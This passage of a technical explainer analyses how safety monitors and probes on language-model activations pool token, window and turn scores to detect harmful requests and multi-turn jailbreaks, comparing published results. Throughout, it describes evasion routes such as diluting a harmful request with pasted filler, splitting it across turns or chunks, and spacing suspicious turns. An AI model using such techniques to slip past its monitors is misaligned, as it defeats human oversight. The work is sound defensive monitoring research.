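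One possible remedy is to sharpen the weights as the text gets longer, for example by multiplying the attention scores by ln n/ln 2,000, where n is the text's length in tokens. An advantage of 5 at 2,000 tokens would become 9.0 at 900,000, and the text would score about +1.8. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* suggests a temperature that adapts to length as a control for future experiments. But multiplying the scores also enlarges accidental advantages. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) warns that a lower temperature makes attention more sensitive to noise and can make it focus too strongly on a distracting token.

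*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes another change, which adds a learned constant to the denominator so that the weights no longer have to sum to one. The head's output then stays close to zero if no token has a high attention score. This would not be enough by itself in a probe, because the filler's weights would still be in the sum. Pooling within short windows avoids the problem more directly.

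### Short and long training data

Kramár and colleagues trained one attention probe only on short inputs and another on short and long inputs together.

| | Short training | Short and long training |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 1.34% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.17% |
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 9.40% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.91% | 29.34% |
| Short harmless coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% |
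| Short hard negatives flagged | 10.07% | 7.04% |

With short training, the attention probe caught 28 of the 231 long attacks, compared with 2 for the averaging probe. Learned weights helped, but the attention probe still missed far too many attacks.

The second column shows that the design can handle long prompts, so the failure in the first column occurred because weights learned from short texts did not generalise to long ones. The logarithmic requirement is a likely explanation. In the 20-turn example, an advantage of 5 already gives a score of 5.1. Raising the advantage to 8 reduces the training loss on that text only from 0.006 to 0.003, so training on short examples does little to increase the advantage. At 900,000 tokens, the same change would raise the score from −1.87 to −0.01.

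Some of the 87.88% miss rate may also be due to the threshold. The probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, so there was room to lower the threshold on long inputs. With an advantage of 7, for example, the harmful text would score −1.13, which is below the threshold of 0 but well above the harmless text's −2. With the spread of 0.5 used earlier, AUROC would be 0.89. Whether the real probe ranked attacks this well can't be determined from the published error rates.

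Training on long prompts didn't make the probe worse on short attacks, but it doubled the small false-alarm rate on ordinary coding requests. The comparison is approximate because the probe's test set was probably slightly different, since no whole number of errors out of 231 attacks gives 1.34%. If the long training prompts were made the same way as the test prompts, by surrounding requests with code repositories, 1.34% may be too optimistic for other kinds of long text.

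The 22-fold increase in training cost came from the volume of data. The researchers had to load it in pieces, use smaller batches and alternate between datasets to keep the mix constant during training. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations of one 900,000-token prompt take up 7.4 gigabytes, and those of 1,000 such prompts 7.4 terabytes.

This drawback affects each training run, not each conversation the probe monitors, so it may be acceptable for a single final probe. It's a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to try many designs or random starting points.

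### A contradiction in the Gemini paper

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raises no false alarms on long harmless prompts and misses most of the attacks. When they introduce MultiMax, however, they write the opposite, that the probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it flags too much. The fourth version of the paper still contains that sentence.

The results are more credible than the sentence, because under the earlier, stricter weighting of errors the attention probe again missed most long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. The same paragraph recommends the maximum because it prevents dilution, which makes a probe flag too little. The description does fit the attention-trained version of MultiMax, which flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, so the two may have been confused.

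The two problems need opposite fixes. Raising the threshold might help a probe that flags too much, but it would make this one miss even more.

### Where learned weights do well

Attention pooling does best when the texts it scores resemble the training texts in length and type. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on Gemma 2 9B activations, using public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, with training and test examples from the same source. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the windowed version and 0.951 for logistic regression. (The paper's prose gives slightly lower figures.) The lead over logistic regression may come partly from the neural network in front of the heads. The windowed version has the same network, so the 0.004 gap between it and the attention probe is a fairer estimate of how much windowing lowers AUROC on texts too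 short to need it.

McKenzie and colleagues also found attention to be among their best pooling rules in tests on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the 100 harmful tokens in the running example would need an advantage of only 2.6.

EleutherAI got less favourable results when it compared attention probes with mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models, using two collections of classification datasets. The mean usually beat the last token on one collection, which included news articles, product reviews and jailbreak prompts, but the reverse was true on the other.

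On the first collection, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean, but single-head probes had mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the second collection, even a single head beat the mean, but eight heads weren't clearly better than the last token. In principle, attention should do at least as well as the last token, because reading only that token is a special case of attention. It didn't, which shows that training can fail to find a good solution that the design allows.

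The optimiser also affects the comparison. The eight-head probe always beat the mean probe when both used AdamW, a common choice, but only beat it most of the time when the mean probe used LBFGS, which suited it better. A builder who adds a mean probe to an existing setup for training attention probes could therefore underestimate how well the mean probe performs.

EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simpler rule is better for the dataset. Attention probes are therefore still useful when the builder doesn't know in advance which simpler rule will be better. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best of these three rules depended on the behaviour and the data, in tests on deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy.

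### Computing the score token by token

Attention pooling seems to require the whole text, because the denominator covers every token. But the query doesn't change as the text grows, so a monitor can keep running sums. For each head it stores the current average A and the total weight Z. When a token arrives with attention score u and value y, the monitor updates both:

Z_new = Z + e^u

A_new = A + (e^u/Z_new)(y − A)

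The monitor can then discard the token's activation. Computation grows in proportion to text length, and memory use stays constant. Since Z can become too large for a computer to represent, Kramár and colleagues store its logarithm instead. Softmax pooling works the same way, with u = s/φ and y = s.

Suppose a conversation starts with 1,000 harmless tokens, each with attention score 0 and value −2, so the weighted average A is −2 and the total weight Z is 1,000. Harmful tokens with attention score 5 and value +6 then arrive. Each has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148, so A rises to −0.97 after the first, −0.17 after the second and +0.46 after the third, and the monitor could raise the alarm within three tokens.

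Unlike a running maximum, this score can fall. If the passage has 100 tokens, about 44,500 harmless tokens in total are enough to bring the score back to 0. A monitor that checks only at the end of a long text would miss a passage it could have caught earlier. Recording the highest value of A solves this for passages near the start, but not for a request that follows 900,000 tokens of code. It also gives harmless texts more chances to cross the threshold, especially in the first few tokens, when a single value can determine the average.

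### What the weights can and can't explain

The attention weights make some errors easier to understand. McKenzie and colleagues give an example of a high-stakes request that the probe classified as low-stakes. The word "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores, and their values were low. Someone looking only at the values would have thought the probe had worked.

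EleutherAI found the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating". In a dataset of biographies, for instance, the probe gave high weight to gender-related words. EleutherAI also found that heads spread their weights more evenly as the number of heads increased. With eight heads, a few tokens may not be enough to explain a score.

A high weight on a word doesn't prove that the probe relies on that word. The activation at "purposes" can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text, so the weight shows where the probe read the evidence, which may not be where the evidence came from. Attention weights inside language models can also mislead, because models often give the first token a large weight although it carries little information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that simple plots of attention make that token look important.

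Dropping a token from the pool and renormalising the remaining weights shows how much the score depends on that token's activation. Deleting the word from the text and running the model again shows how much the score depends on the word itself. If dropping the token lowers the score but deleting the word doesn't, the activation probably carried information from other tokens.

Adding up the weights on the harmful passage helps explain why a probe missed an attack. In the running example, the passage needs 25% of the total weight to reach the threshold. If it gets 2%, the filler has diluted it, and windows or training on long texts may help. If it gets 60% and the text still scores low, the passage's values are too low, and more weight won't be enough.

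## Scoring a conversation turn by turn

A conversation is already divided into turns, so a builder can pool token scores within each turn instead of choosing a window length. Harmless text in one turn then can't dilute another turn's score. The monitor still has to combine the turn scores into one verdict, and how it combines them affects whether it can catch harm that builds up over several turns.

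### The procedure

1. Mark where each turn starts and ends. The boundaries should come from the application's own record of messages, because a user can paste in text that looks like a new turn.
2. Pool the token scores within each turn, using any of the rules described so far.
3. Combine the turn scores into one score and compare it with the threshold.

In the 20-turn example, the harmful turn averages +6 and the other 19 average −2. The highest turn score is +6, so the monitor flags the conversation at a threshold of 0 and would still flag it after a thousand more harmless turns.

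Averaging within turns gives no protection against harmless text in the same turn. If the user pastes 900 harmless tokens into the harmful message, that turn scores

(100 × 6 + 900 × (−2))/1,000 = −1.2

and the monitor misses it. Long turns therefore need splitting, and the pieces should overlap. With separate pieces of 200 tokens, a boundary could cut the harmful passage in half, and both pieces would average exactly 0. If a new 200-token piece starts every 100 tokens, at least one piece contains the whole passage and averages +2.

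Very short turns have noisy averages. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a 100-token turn and about 1.2 for a three-token turn such as "ok, thanks". Pooling each short turn with a neighbouring turn reduces this noise.

### Combining the turn scores

The simplest rule scores a conversation by its highest turn score. Like taking the maximum over tokens, this produces more false alarms as the number of scored units grows, though a conversation has far fewer turns than tokens.

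Another rule flags a conversation if at least some number of turns, say two, score above a threshold. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the maximum flags 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations and the two-turn rule flags 1.7%. But the two-turn rule misses a user who makes a single harmful request. It also flags 60% of harmless 200-turn conversations, so it's better to count only recent turns, such as the last 20.

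A decaying sum adds up suspicion over time and gradually forgets it. With u for the score of turn t, one version is

Dₜ = 0.8 Dₜ₋₁ + max(uₜ + 2, 0)

Here each turn contributes the amount by which its score exceeds −2, the typical harmless score. Because turns below −2 count as zero, a user can't use very innocent messages to offset later harmful ones. The conversation's score is the highest value D reaches.

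The table compares these rules on four 20-turn conversations.

| Conversation | Mean | Highest turn | Turns above −1 | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: one turn at +6, the rest at −2 | −1.6 | +6 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Harmful: every turn at −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Harmless: every turn at −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Harmless: one turn at +1, the rest at −2 | −1.85 | +1 | 1 | 3.0 |

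With a threshold of 5, only the decaying sum separates the two harmful conversations from the two harmless ones. It crosses the threshold at the fifth turn of the slow conversation. I chose the numbers to show what the rule can do, and it would fail on others. A harmless conversation whose turns all score −0.9 would reach 5.4, which is above the threshold. A patient user could avoid detection by spacing out suspicious turns, because only 11% of a turn's contribution remains after ten turns.

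A small sequence model takes the turn scores, or a vector for each turn, in order and learns from labelled conversations how to combine them. Unlike the maximum or a count, it can take the order of turns into account. For example, it can learn that a refusal followed by three rephrasings of the same request is a bad sign.

### A turn in context or a turn alone

"Scoring each turn" can describe two designs. In-context scoring uses activations the model computed with the conversation so far as input, but pools only over the turn's tokens. In isolated scoring, a model is given only the text of that turn.

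Suppose a user writes "And which of those leaves no record?" On its own, the question could be about private browsing, but after a discussion of ways to take money from an employer's accounts, the user is probably asking how to hide a theft. The activations at "those" can reflect that discussion when the model processes the turn in context, but not when the turn is scored in isolation.

Isolated scoring also requires a second pass over every token, so the probe loses most of its compute advantage if the second model is as large as the first.

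Isolated scoring protects a turn's score from the influence of earlier text, so a cover story in the first message can't affect the score of the tenth. With in-context scoring, a cover story might lower later scores, and a harmful third turn might raise the scores of harmless turns after it. Those raised scores help detection, but they can send a reviewer to the wrong turn.

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that judges replies in context, which is evidence that context helps. These classifiers are separate language models, not probes. In the older system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the reply without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade this system by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt.

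An exchange classifier replaced both earlier classifiers. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the conversation as context. Paid testers tried to get the old and new systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

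| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute | 100% | 150% |

The vulnerability rate fell by about half, but this comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If both systems had the same true rate, two or fewer of the 15 would occur in the exchange classifier's share of the queries about 25% of the time. Two later Anthropic systems that also judge exchanges had similar or lower rates, and including their results lowers this probability to 4–5%. However, those systems used newer models, and their testers worked under different rules.

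Besides context, the two systems differed in size and in what they guarded. The older system checked replies with a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and the two guarded different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little, but the larger classifier could account for part of the improvement. The exchange classifier's lower refusal rate suggests that it didn't find more attacks simply by refusing more.

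### Judging pieces separately

Chen and colleagues tested isolated scoring as a remedy for the dilution they had measured in guardrails. Their method, chunked detection, splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each piece and flags the whole text if the guardrail flags any piece. It needs no training and no access to the guardrail's internals.

The table shows the average F1 score of six guardrails on texts of 32,768 words. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Without chunking, the average was 40.2.

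| Piece length | Number of pieces | F1 | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% |

Chunking nearly doubles F1 at every piece length. The shortest pieces cause more than twice as many false alarms as the longest, but F1 barely reflects this because 58% of the test texts were harmful. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 34.9% would make nearly every flag wrong. Ordinary documents might cause even more false alarms, since the filler here came from passages that guardrails had already classified as safe.

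For practical use, Chen and colleagues choose the piece length based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. They also run the guardrail on the whole text first and keep its verdict if it flags the text. Across all lengths, this raised F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The method processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single run at 256 words, and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. Part of that increase comes from the first run on the whole text, and much of the rest probably comes from repeating the guardrail's instructions for every piece.

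The gain depended heavily on the guardrail. Averaged over five test sets, two versions of Nvidia's NemotronGuard improved by 40 points, while PolyGuard, which already worked well on long texts, didn't improve. With real chats as filler, where detection had been worst, average F1 rose from 47 to 71.

On one test set, made up of prompts filled with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, detection rose from 74% to 100%. This is an easy case for chunking because almost any piece of such a prompt contains something harmful. The set also has no harmless texts on which to measure false alarms.

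Chunking loses any information that depends on more than one chunk, so a request split over three chunks might look harmless in each. On another set of attacks, keeping the whole-text verdict as well raised detection from 80.2% to 80.8%, which means chunking alone had missed a few attacks that the whole-text verdict caught. The real loss could be much larger, because most of the harmful samples were short items that made sense on their own.

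A probe can avoid part of this loss with in-context scoring, which splits only the pooling.

### Harm that emerges across turns

Some harmful conversations contain no turn that would count as harmful by itself. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes several patterns. A user may start with a harmless topic and move slowly towards a harmful one, or divide a harmful task into questions that each look ordinary. A user may also end by asking the model to turn an earlier, innocent discussion into something harmful.

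If every turn looks exactly like ordinary conversation on its own, no way of combining separately computed scores will help. A decaying sum, for example, works only if the individual turns are at least slightly suspicious. With in-context scoring, later turns may score high because the model has connected them with the earlier ones.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on escalating conversations about cyberattacks, and on harmless multi-turn conversations about security that resemble them:

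| Monitor | Escalating attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Selected windowed probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 19.67% |

None of these monitors scores turns separately, but the table shows how well pooling over a whole conversation works when the conversation escalates. The probes' training data included multi-turn attacks and look-alikes, so a completely unfamiliar format doesn't explain their errors.

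The running average isn't a good monitor here because it flags many harmless conversations, even though it misses the fewest attacks. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a rough score, which is 0 for random flagging. The running average scores 19 points, the mean 28, the windowed probe 62 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67. I wouldn't rank the last two, because their false-alarm rates differ by only about five conversations in a small harmless set.

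A ten-token window catches nearly three-quarters of attacks that develop over many turns. This could be because most of these attacks eventually contain an openly harmful request, or because the activations in the window reflect the conversation before it. The error rates are compatible with both explanations. Scoring the same turns without the earlier conversation would help distinguish them, since only turns with openly harmful requests would still score high.

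### Measuring how activations change between turns

Instead of waiting for a single suspicious turn, a monitor can measure how far the model's internal state moves during a conversation. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, takes the activation at the last token of each user turn, with all earlier messages in view. Five numbers then describe how these activations change:

- the distance from the previous turn's activation;
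- the cosine similarity of the two activations (1 means that they point in the same direction);
- the total distance travelled since the first turn;
- the average distance per step;
- the change in distance from one step to the next.

For example, if three turns have the activations (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 1), the steps between them have lengths 5 and 3. At the third turn, the total step length is 8, the average is 4 and the change from the previous step length is −2. The cosine similarity between the second and third activations is 0.86.

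A classifier made of 300 decision trees estimates the probability of an attack from these five numbers and the current activation. It flags the conversation if the probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn. The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then escalates will move the activations further than an ordinary user would.

Adding the five numbers raised detection for Gemma 3 27B from 76.2% to 93.8% on 797 synthetic held-out conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The published comparison gives no false-alarm rate for the version without them, so part of the increase could come from flagging more conversations overall.

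Kulkarni's results were much weaker on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between the public and various language models. A probe trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless real ones. Real users often change the subject, which such a probe might misclassify as an attacker's change of direction.

Kulkarni then added 1,200 real chats and 300 conversations from an attack benchmark to the training data. The probes for four models now detected 52% to 58% of the harmful real chats and flagged 5% to 7% of the harmless ones. The paper's summary gives a wider range for detection, 47% to 71%. Probes trained without the attack benchmark detected none of its conversations.

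The paper's headline result, 89.4% detection at 2.4% false alarms, is for one model on a mixture of sources. Only 166 of the 963 attacks in that mixture came from real chats. The detection rate agrees with the separate results for each source, but averaging the sources' false-alarm rates, weighted by their number of harmless conversations, gives about 4.6% rather than 2.4%.

Even the real chats provide little evidence about harm that emerges across turns. An automatic moderation tool labeled them one message at a time, so a chat counted as an attack only if the tool flagged at least one message.

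### Learning from the sequence of turns

The classifier that Hu and colleagues published in June 2026 combines isolated and in-context reading. It runs its own language model on the text, so it isn't a probe of the monitored model.

A small model with 278 million parameters reads each turn alone and produces a summary vector for the turn and a vector for every token. A second network then lets the turn summaries attend to each other, so it can detect escalation or a return to a refused request. It can also attend to individual tokens in any turn. A final layer turns the result into a probability for the whole conversation.

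Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. They also removed parts of the second network to see what each contributed:

| Version | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Token details only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean of turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing turns with each other produces most of the improvement in detection over averaging. Looking back at the tokens improves detection only slightly but nearly halves the false alarms.

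Hu and colleagues attribute the 16.5-point gap between the mean and the full model to dilution and the lack of attention between turns. But the full model also has several extra layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. More importantly for a builder, the comparison doesn't include the highest turn score, which should do well on some of the attacks because they insert one harmful turn into a harmless conversation. The experiment shows that averaging turns is a poor choice, but it doesn't show that a builder needs a sequence model.

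Another serious limitation is that the classifier reads only 256 tokens of each turn and only the most recent 24 turns. In the earlier example of a harmful message with 900 pasted tokens, it would not read about three-quarters of the message. Splitting long messages into several turns would fix this, but would use up the 24-turn limit faster.

The harmless test conversations include 2,800 real chats from the WildChat collection and several hundred from other real sources. At least 55% of the attacks were generated for the project. Hu and colleagues don't report separate results for real and generated conversations, so the false-alarm rate on real chats may differ from the reported 2.8%.

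### Could length explain the gains?

If attacks in a dataset tend to have more turns than harmless conversations, a classifier can do well by detecting length. Methods that follow the whole sequence are especially prone to this because they have access to the number of turns.

Kulkarni's total distance can only grow as a conversation continues, even if the user never does anything wrong. Flagging conversations on that number alone caught at least 99% of attacks, but also 29% to 62% of harmless conversations. Kulkarni noticed the risk and removed the turn number from the classifier's inputs, which raised detection by 1.2 points. But the remaining inputs still reveal it, because

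total distance/average distance per step = number of turns − 1

In the small example, 8/4 = 2, so this is the third turn. Decision trees can learn an approximation of this ratio.

The results on the real chats are some evidence against length as the main explanation. A probe that simply flagged long conversations should raise more false alarms on them, but the false alarm rate fell from 4.6–5.7% for chats of up to 10 turns to at most 2.9% for those with more than 20. Detection also fell, from 53–58% to 31–42%. These probes were trained partly on real chats, though, so length may still have contributed to the original gain on synthetic conversations.

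Early warnings are harder to interpret. When Kulkarni lengthened the phase in which the attacker steers towards the harmful request, from about 2 turns to 7, the share of attacks flagged before the first openly harmful turn rose from 22–26% to 66–83%. A longer phase gives the probe more evidence, but it also gives the probe more chances to fire and the total distance more time to grow. Separating these effects would require harmless conversations of the same length.

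Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations to control for length, but without a separate false-alarm rate for them, we can't tell whether length affects the results. The full model raised about 230 false alarms on 8,182 harmless conversations, so it could have flagged most of the long ones and still had an overall rate of 2.8%.

Hu and colleagues' analysis of attention has a similar weakness. The model gave turn 21 up to 16 times as much attention in attacks as in harmless conversations, which they interpret as a learned ability to detect escalation. But an eight-turn conversation has no turn 21, so if the harmless conversations were shorter on average, some of that difference would appear even if the model treated late turns the same way in both groups.

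A builder can test whether length predicts which conversations are attacks by training a classifier on only the number of turns and tokens. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, it is fairer to compare the sequence model with the highest turn score on attacks and harmless conversations that have the same number of turns, with both methods set to the same false-alarm rate.

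## Training when only the whole conversation is labelled

A builder who wants a separate score for every turn or window usually has only one label per conversation to train on. In the 20-turn example, copying the label "harmful" onto every token labels 100 tokens correctly and the other 1,900 incorrectly. The label "harmless" doesn't have this problem, because it is correct for every token.

### Multiple-instance learning

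Multiple-instance learning is a branch of machine learning for data of this kind. Each example is a bag of items, and only the bag has a label. In the standard form, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. Fujikawa and Sato use it to detect false statements, with a model's answer as the bag and the activations of its tokens as the items.

Maximum pooling fits this definition. When the probe trains on the highest token score, a harmful conversation needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a harmless one must score low. However, the probe learns from only one token per conversation in each update. Early in training, when the probe's weights are still close to random, that token may have nothing to do with the harm.

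With averaging, a probe learns from every token, but dilution weakens the training signal as well as the final score. For a linear probe, the gradient of the mean score with respect to the weights is the average activation, so if 5% of the tokens are harmful, they contribute only 5% of it. Fujikawa and Sato prove a version of this for their network. If only s of an answer's T tokens are informative and the rest contribute nothing, the squared size of the gradient is larger under maximum pooling than under averaging, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)². With 100 informative tokens out of 2,000, (T/s)² is 400. In real answers, however, uninformative tokens do contribute something, and the proof doesn't show that training finishes sooner with maximum pooling.

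The definition suits a harmful request in a long document better than it suits 20 slightly suspicious turns. It can still work for a slow escalation if the items are activations rather than words, because a late token's activation can reflect the earlier turns.

### Two conversations with the same opening

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) uses two conversations to show what goes wrong when every token gets the conversation's label. Suppose both begin with the same harmless questions about cleaning products. The user then asks how to make a toxic gas from the products in conversation A, and how to remove a wine stain in conversation B.

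Activations depend only on earlier text, so they are identical throughout the shared opening. The probe must therefore give each opening token the same probability of harm, q, in both conversations. The label is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the two losses add up to

−ln q − ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. If the probe correctly scores the harmless opening at −2, which gives q = 0.12, the loss rises to 2.25. Training therefore pushes q towards 0.5 on text that contains no harm.

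More generally, it pushes q towards the share of training conversations starting with that opening that later turn harmful, so the probe learns to forecast harm instead of detecting it. A monitor that can stop a reply at any token could then block a user for asking about cleaning products.

### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues change the per-token loss in two ways. They first replace each token score with the average over the latest 16 tokens, s̄ₜ. They then give each position a weight that depends on its own smoothed score:

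ωₜ = e^(s̄ₜ/τ)/(Σ e^(s̄ⱼ/τ))

loss = Σ ωₜ × (loss at position t)

The temperature τ is 1. The loss at each position compares the sigmoid of s̄ₜ with the conversation's label. The weights multiply these losses, whereas in softmax pooling they multiply the scores.

The table shows the effect on three conversations with 2,000 positions each, ignoring windows that straddle the edge of a passage.

| Training example | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
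|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 100 positions at +6, the rest at −2 | 2.02 | 0.016 |
| Harmless: all positions at −2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harmless: 20 positions at +6, the rest at −2 | 0.19 | 5.8 |

In the harmful conversation, the probe already behaves as intended, but equal weights penalise it heavily for low scores on the 1,900 harmless positions. Softmax weights give those positions only 0.6% of the total weight, so their low scores add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless conversation, softmax weighting makes a brief false alarm add much more to the loss than equal weighting, which dilutes it with the many correct predictions. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because a confidently harmless opening would then get a large weight in a harmful conversation.

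Smoothing averages token scores over a window, so a single high score has little effect on the loss. In a 16-token window, one token at +6 among tokens at −2 raises the average only to −1.5. The loss therefore stays high if the conversation is labelled harmful and low if it is labelled harmless. To reduce the loss on a harmful conversation, the probe has to give high scores to a run of tokens.

The published formula doesn't specify whether to treat the weights as constants when computing gradients, so anyone reimplementing it must choose. With constant weights, a harmful label still raises the opening's scores slightly. If the gradient also passes through the weights, training can reduce the loss by giving the opening less weight, which in the example lowers the opening's scores. In a harmless conversation with a false alarm, the same mechanism has the unwanted effect of slightly raising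 the ordinary positions' scores, because higher scores there take weight away from the false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Either change alone lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further, to about 1.4%.

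A window of around 16 tokens worked best. Performance was worse without smoothing and with very long windows. Two losses based on the highest score so far also did worse, including one that started as an ordinary per-token loss and gradually switched to the highest score. These results come from one kind of misuse and a fixed set of attacks, so the best window may differ for other tasks.

In the same study, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

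### Do these losses teach sensitive words?

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, whose authors include two lead authors of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, argues that the training objective contributes to such false alarms. Softmax weights concentrate training on the highest-scoring positions. If most harmful examples mention a dangerous pathogen, the probe can reach a low loss by responding to the pathogen's name, and further training then teaches it little else. Adding more harmless expert text should discourage this, but the researchers note that the earlier training data already contained a lot of it.

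The training objective is unlikely to be the only reason probes rely on particular words. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers reading only the last token also relied on words and phrasing, although they have no pooling rule that could favour particular words. *Segment-Level Coherence* also includes a test set of 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, written around 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on this set than on the main tests, and so did a fine-tuned language model that doesn't pool token scores.

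*The Illusion of Intent* instead changes the training examples, using a paired training method called Contrastive Intent Probing to discourage such shortcuts. The two conversations about cleaning products would make a useful pair, since they share most of their vocabulary but differ in what the user wants.

*Segment-Level Coherence* keeps the 16-token averages and changes the objective in two ways:

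1. The probe averages the 8 highest windows of a conversation and computes one loss from that average.
2. In harmless conversations only, the loss includes a penalty for uneven window scores, with a weight of 0.01.

The penalty is the variance of the window scores, with each window weighted by the sigmoid of half its score, so high-scoring windows count most. If a harmless text has three windows at −2 and one at +2, the weighted mean is −0.1 and the variance is 4.0, which adds 0.04 to the loss. If all its windows score −1, the variance is zero and the penalty adds nothing.

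The researchers don't apply the penalty to harmful conversations because the scores in those conversations should be uneven, high in the harmful passage and low elsewhere. When they applied it to harmful conversations too, performance on chemical-weapons tests fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

### How spread out must the evidence be?

The 8 windows being averaged can all come from one short passage, although the researchers describe this method as requiring distributed evidence. A new window starts at every token, and the chosen windows can overlap. Eight adjacent windows of 16 tokens span only 16 + 7 = 23 tokens, perhaps a single sentence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so their scores are similar and the top 8 will often be neighbours.

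The table compares the highest window, the study's rule and a stricter version with 8 windows that can't overlap. In each text, the tokens outside the passage score −2.

| Passage scoring +6 | Highest window | Average of top 8 | Top 8 without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 5 tokens | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 16 tokens | +6 | +5 | −1.0 |
| 100 tokens | +6 | +6 | +4.3 |

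The study's rule gives a short sensitive phrase exactly the same score as the highest window does. A five-token phrase fits inside 12 windows, so it can account for all 8 high windows the rule requires. The same is true of any phrase of up to nine tokens surrounded by uniform text. The requirement therefore doesn't prevent one term from deciding the score.

If the windows couldn't overlap, the monitor would need evidence from 128 tokens. This would stop a short phrase from triggering the monitor, but the monitor would also miss the 16-token request at a threshold of 0.

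The variance penalty doesn't require evidence from several places either. Its formula ignores the order of the windows, although the researchers say it encourages neighbouring tokens to agree. The penalty can still discourage spikes, and the trained probe's scores did vary less.

The new top-8 loss may instead help because it excludes everything outside the chosen windows, so a harmful label has no direct effect on the rest of the text. The softmax-weighted loss gives every position in a harmful conversation at least a little weight. Comparing otherwise identical probes trained with the single highest window, 8 adjacent windows and 8 separated windows would help show whether spreading the evidence matters.

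### What the gains amount to

The study reports that the new objective improves detection by 35.55% at a 1% false-alarm rate. This figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the older probe detected 50% of harmful conversations, the new one would detect about 86% under the first reading and 68% under the second.

The gain in detection rate is probably in percentage points. The same sentence reports a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, which is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%. The relative increase would be about 26%. But the abstract says "relative to strong streaming baselines", which could mean a relative increase, and the detection rates appear only in a chart, so the text doesn't confirm either reading.

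The headline numbers are for biological harm, averaged over two test sets. One combines about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other is an in-house collection of conversations about biology, some of which violate policy. The published averages imply the older probe's score on the in-house set. All values are log-space AUROC, in per cent:

| Model and test set | Softmax-weighted loss | Top 8 with penalty |
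|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, attacks and WildChat | 86.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, in-house biology | 35.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, attacks and WildChat | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, in-house biology | 46.9 | 74.0 |

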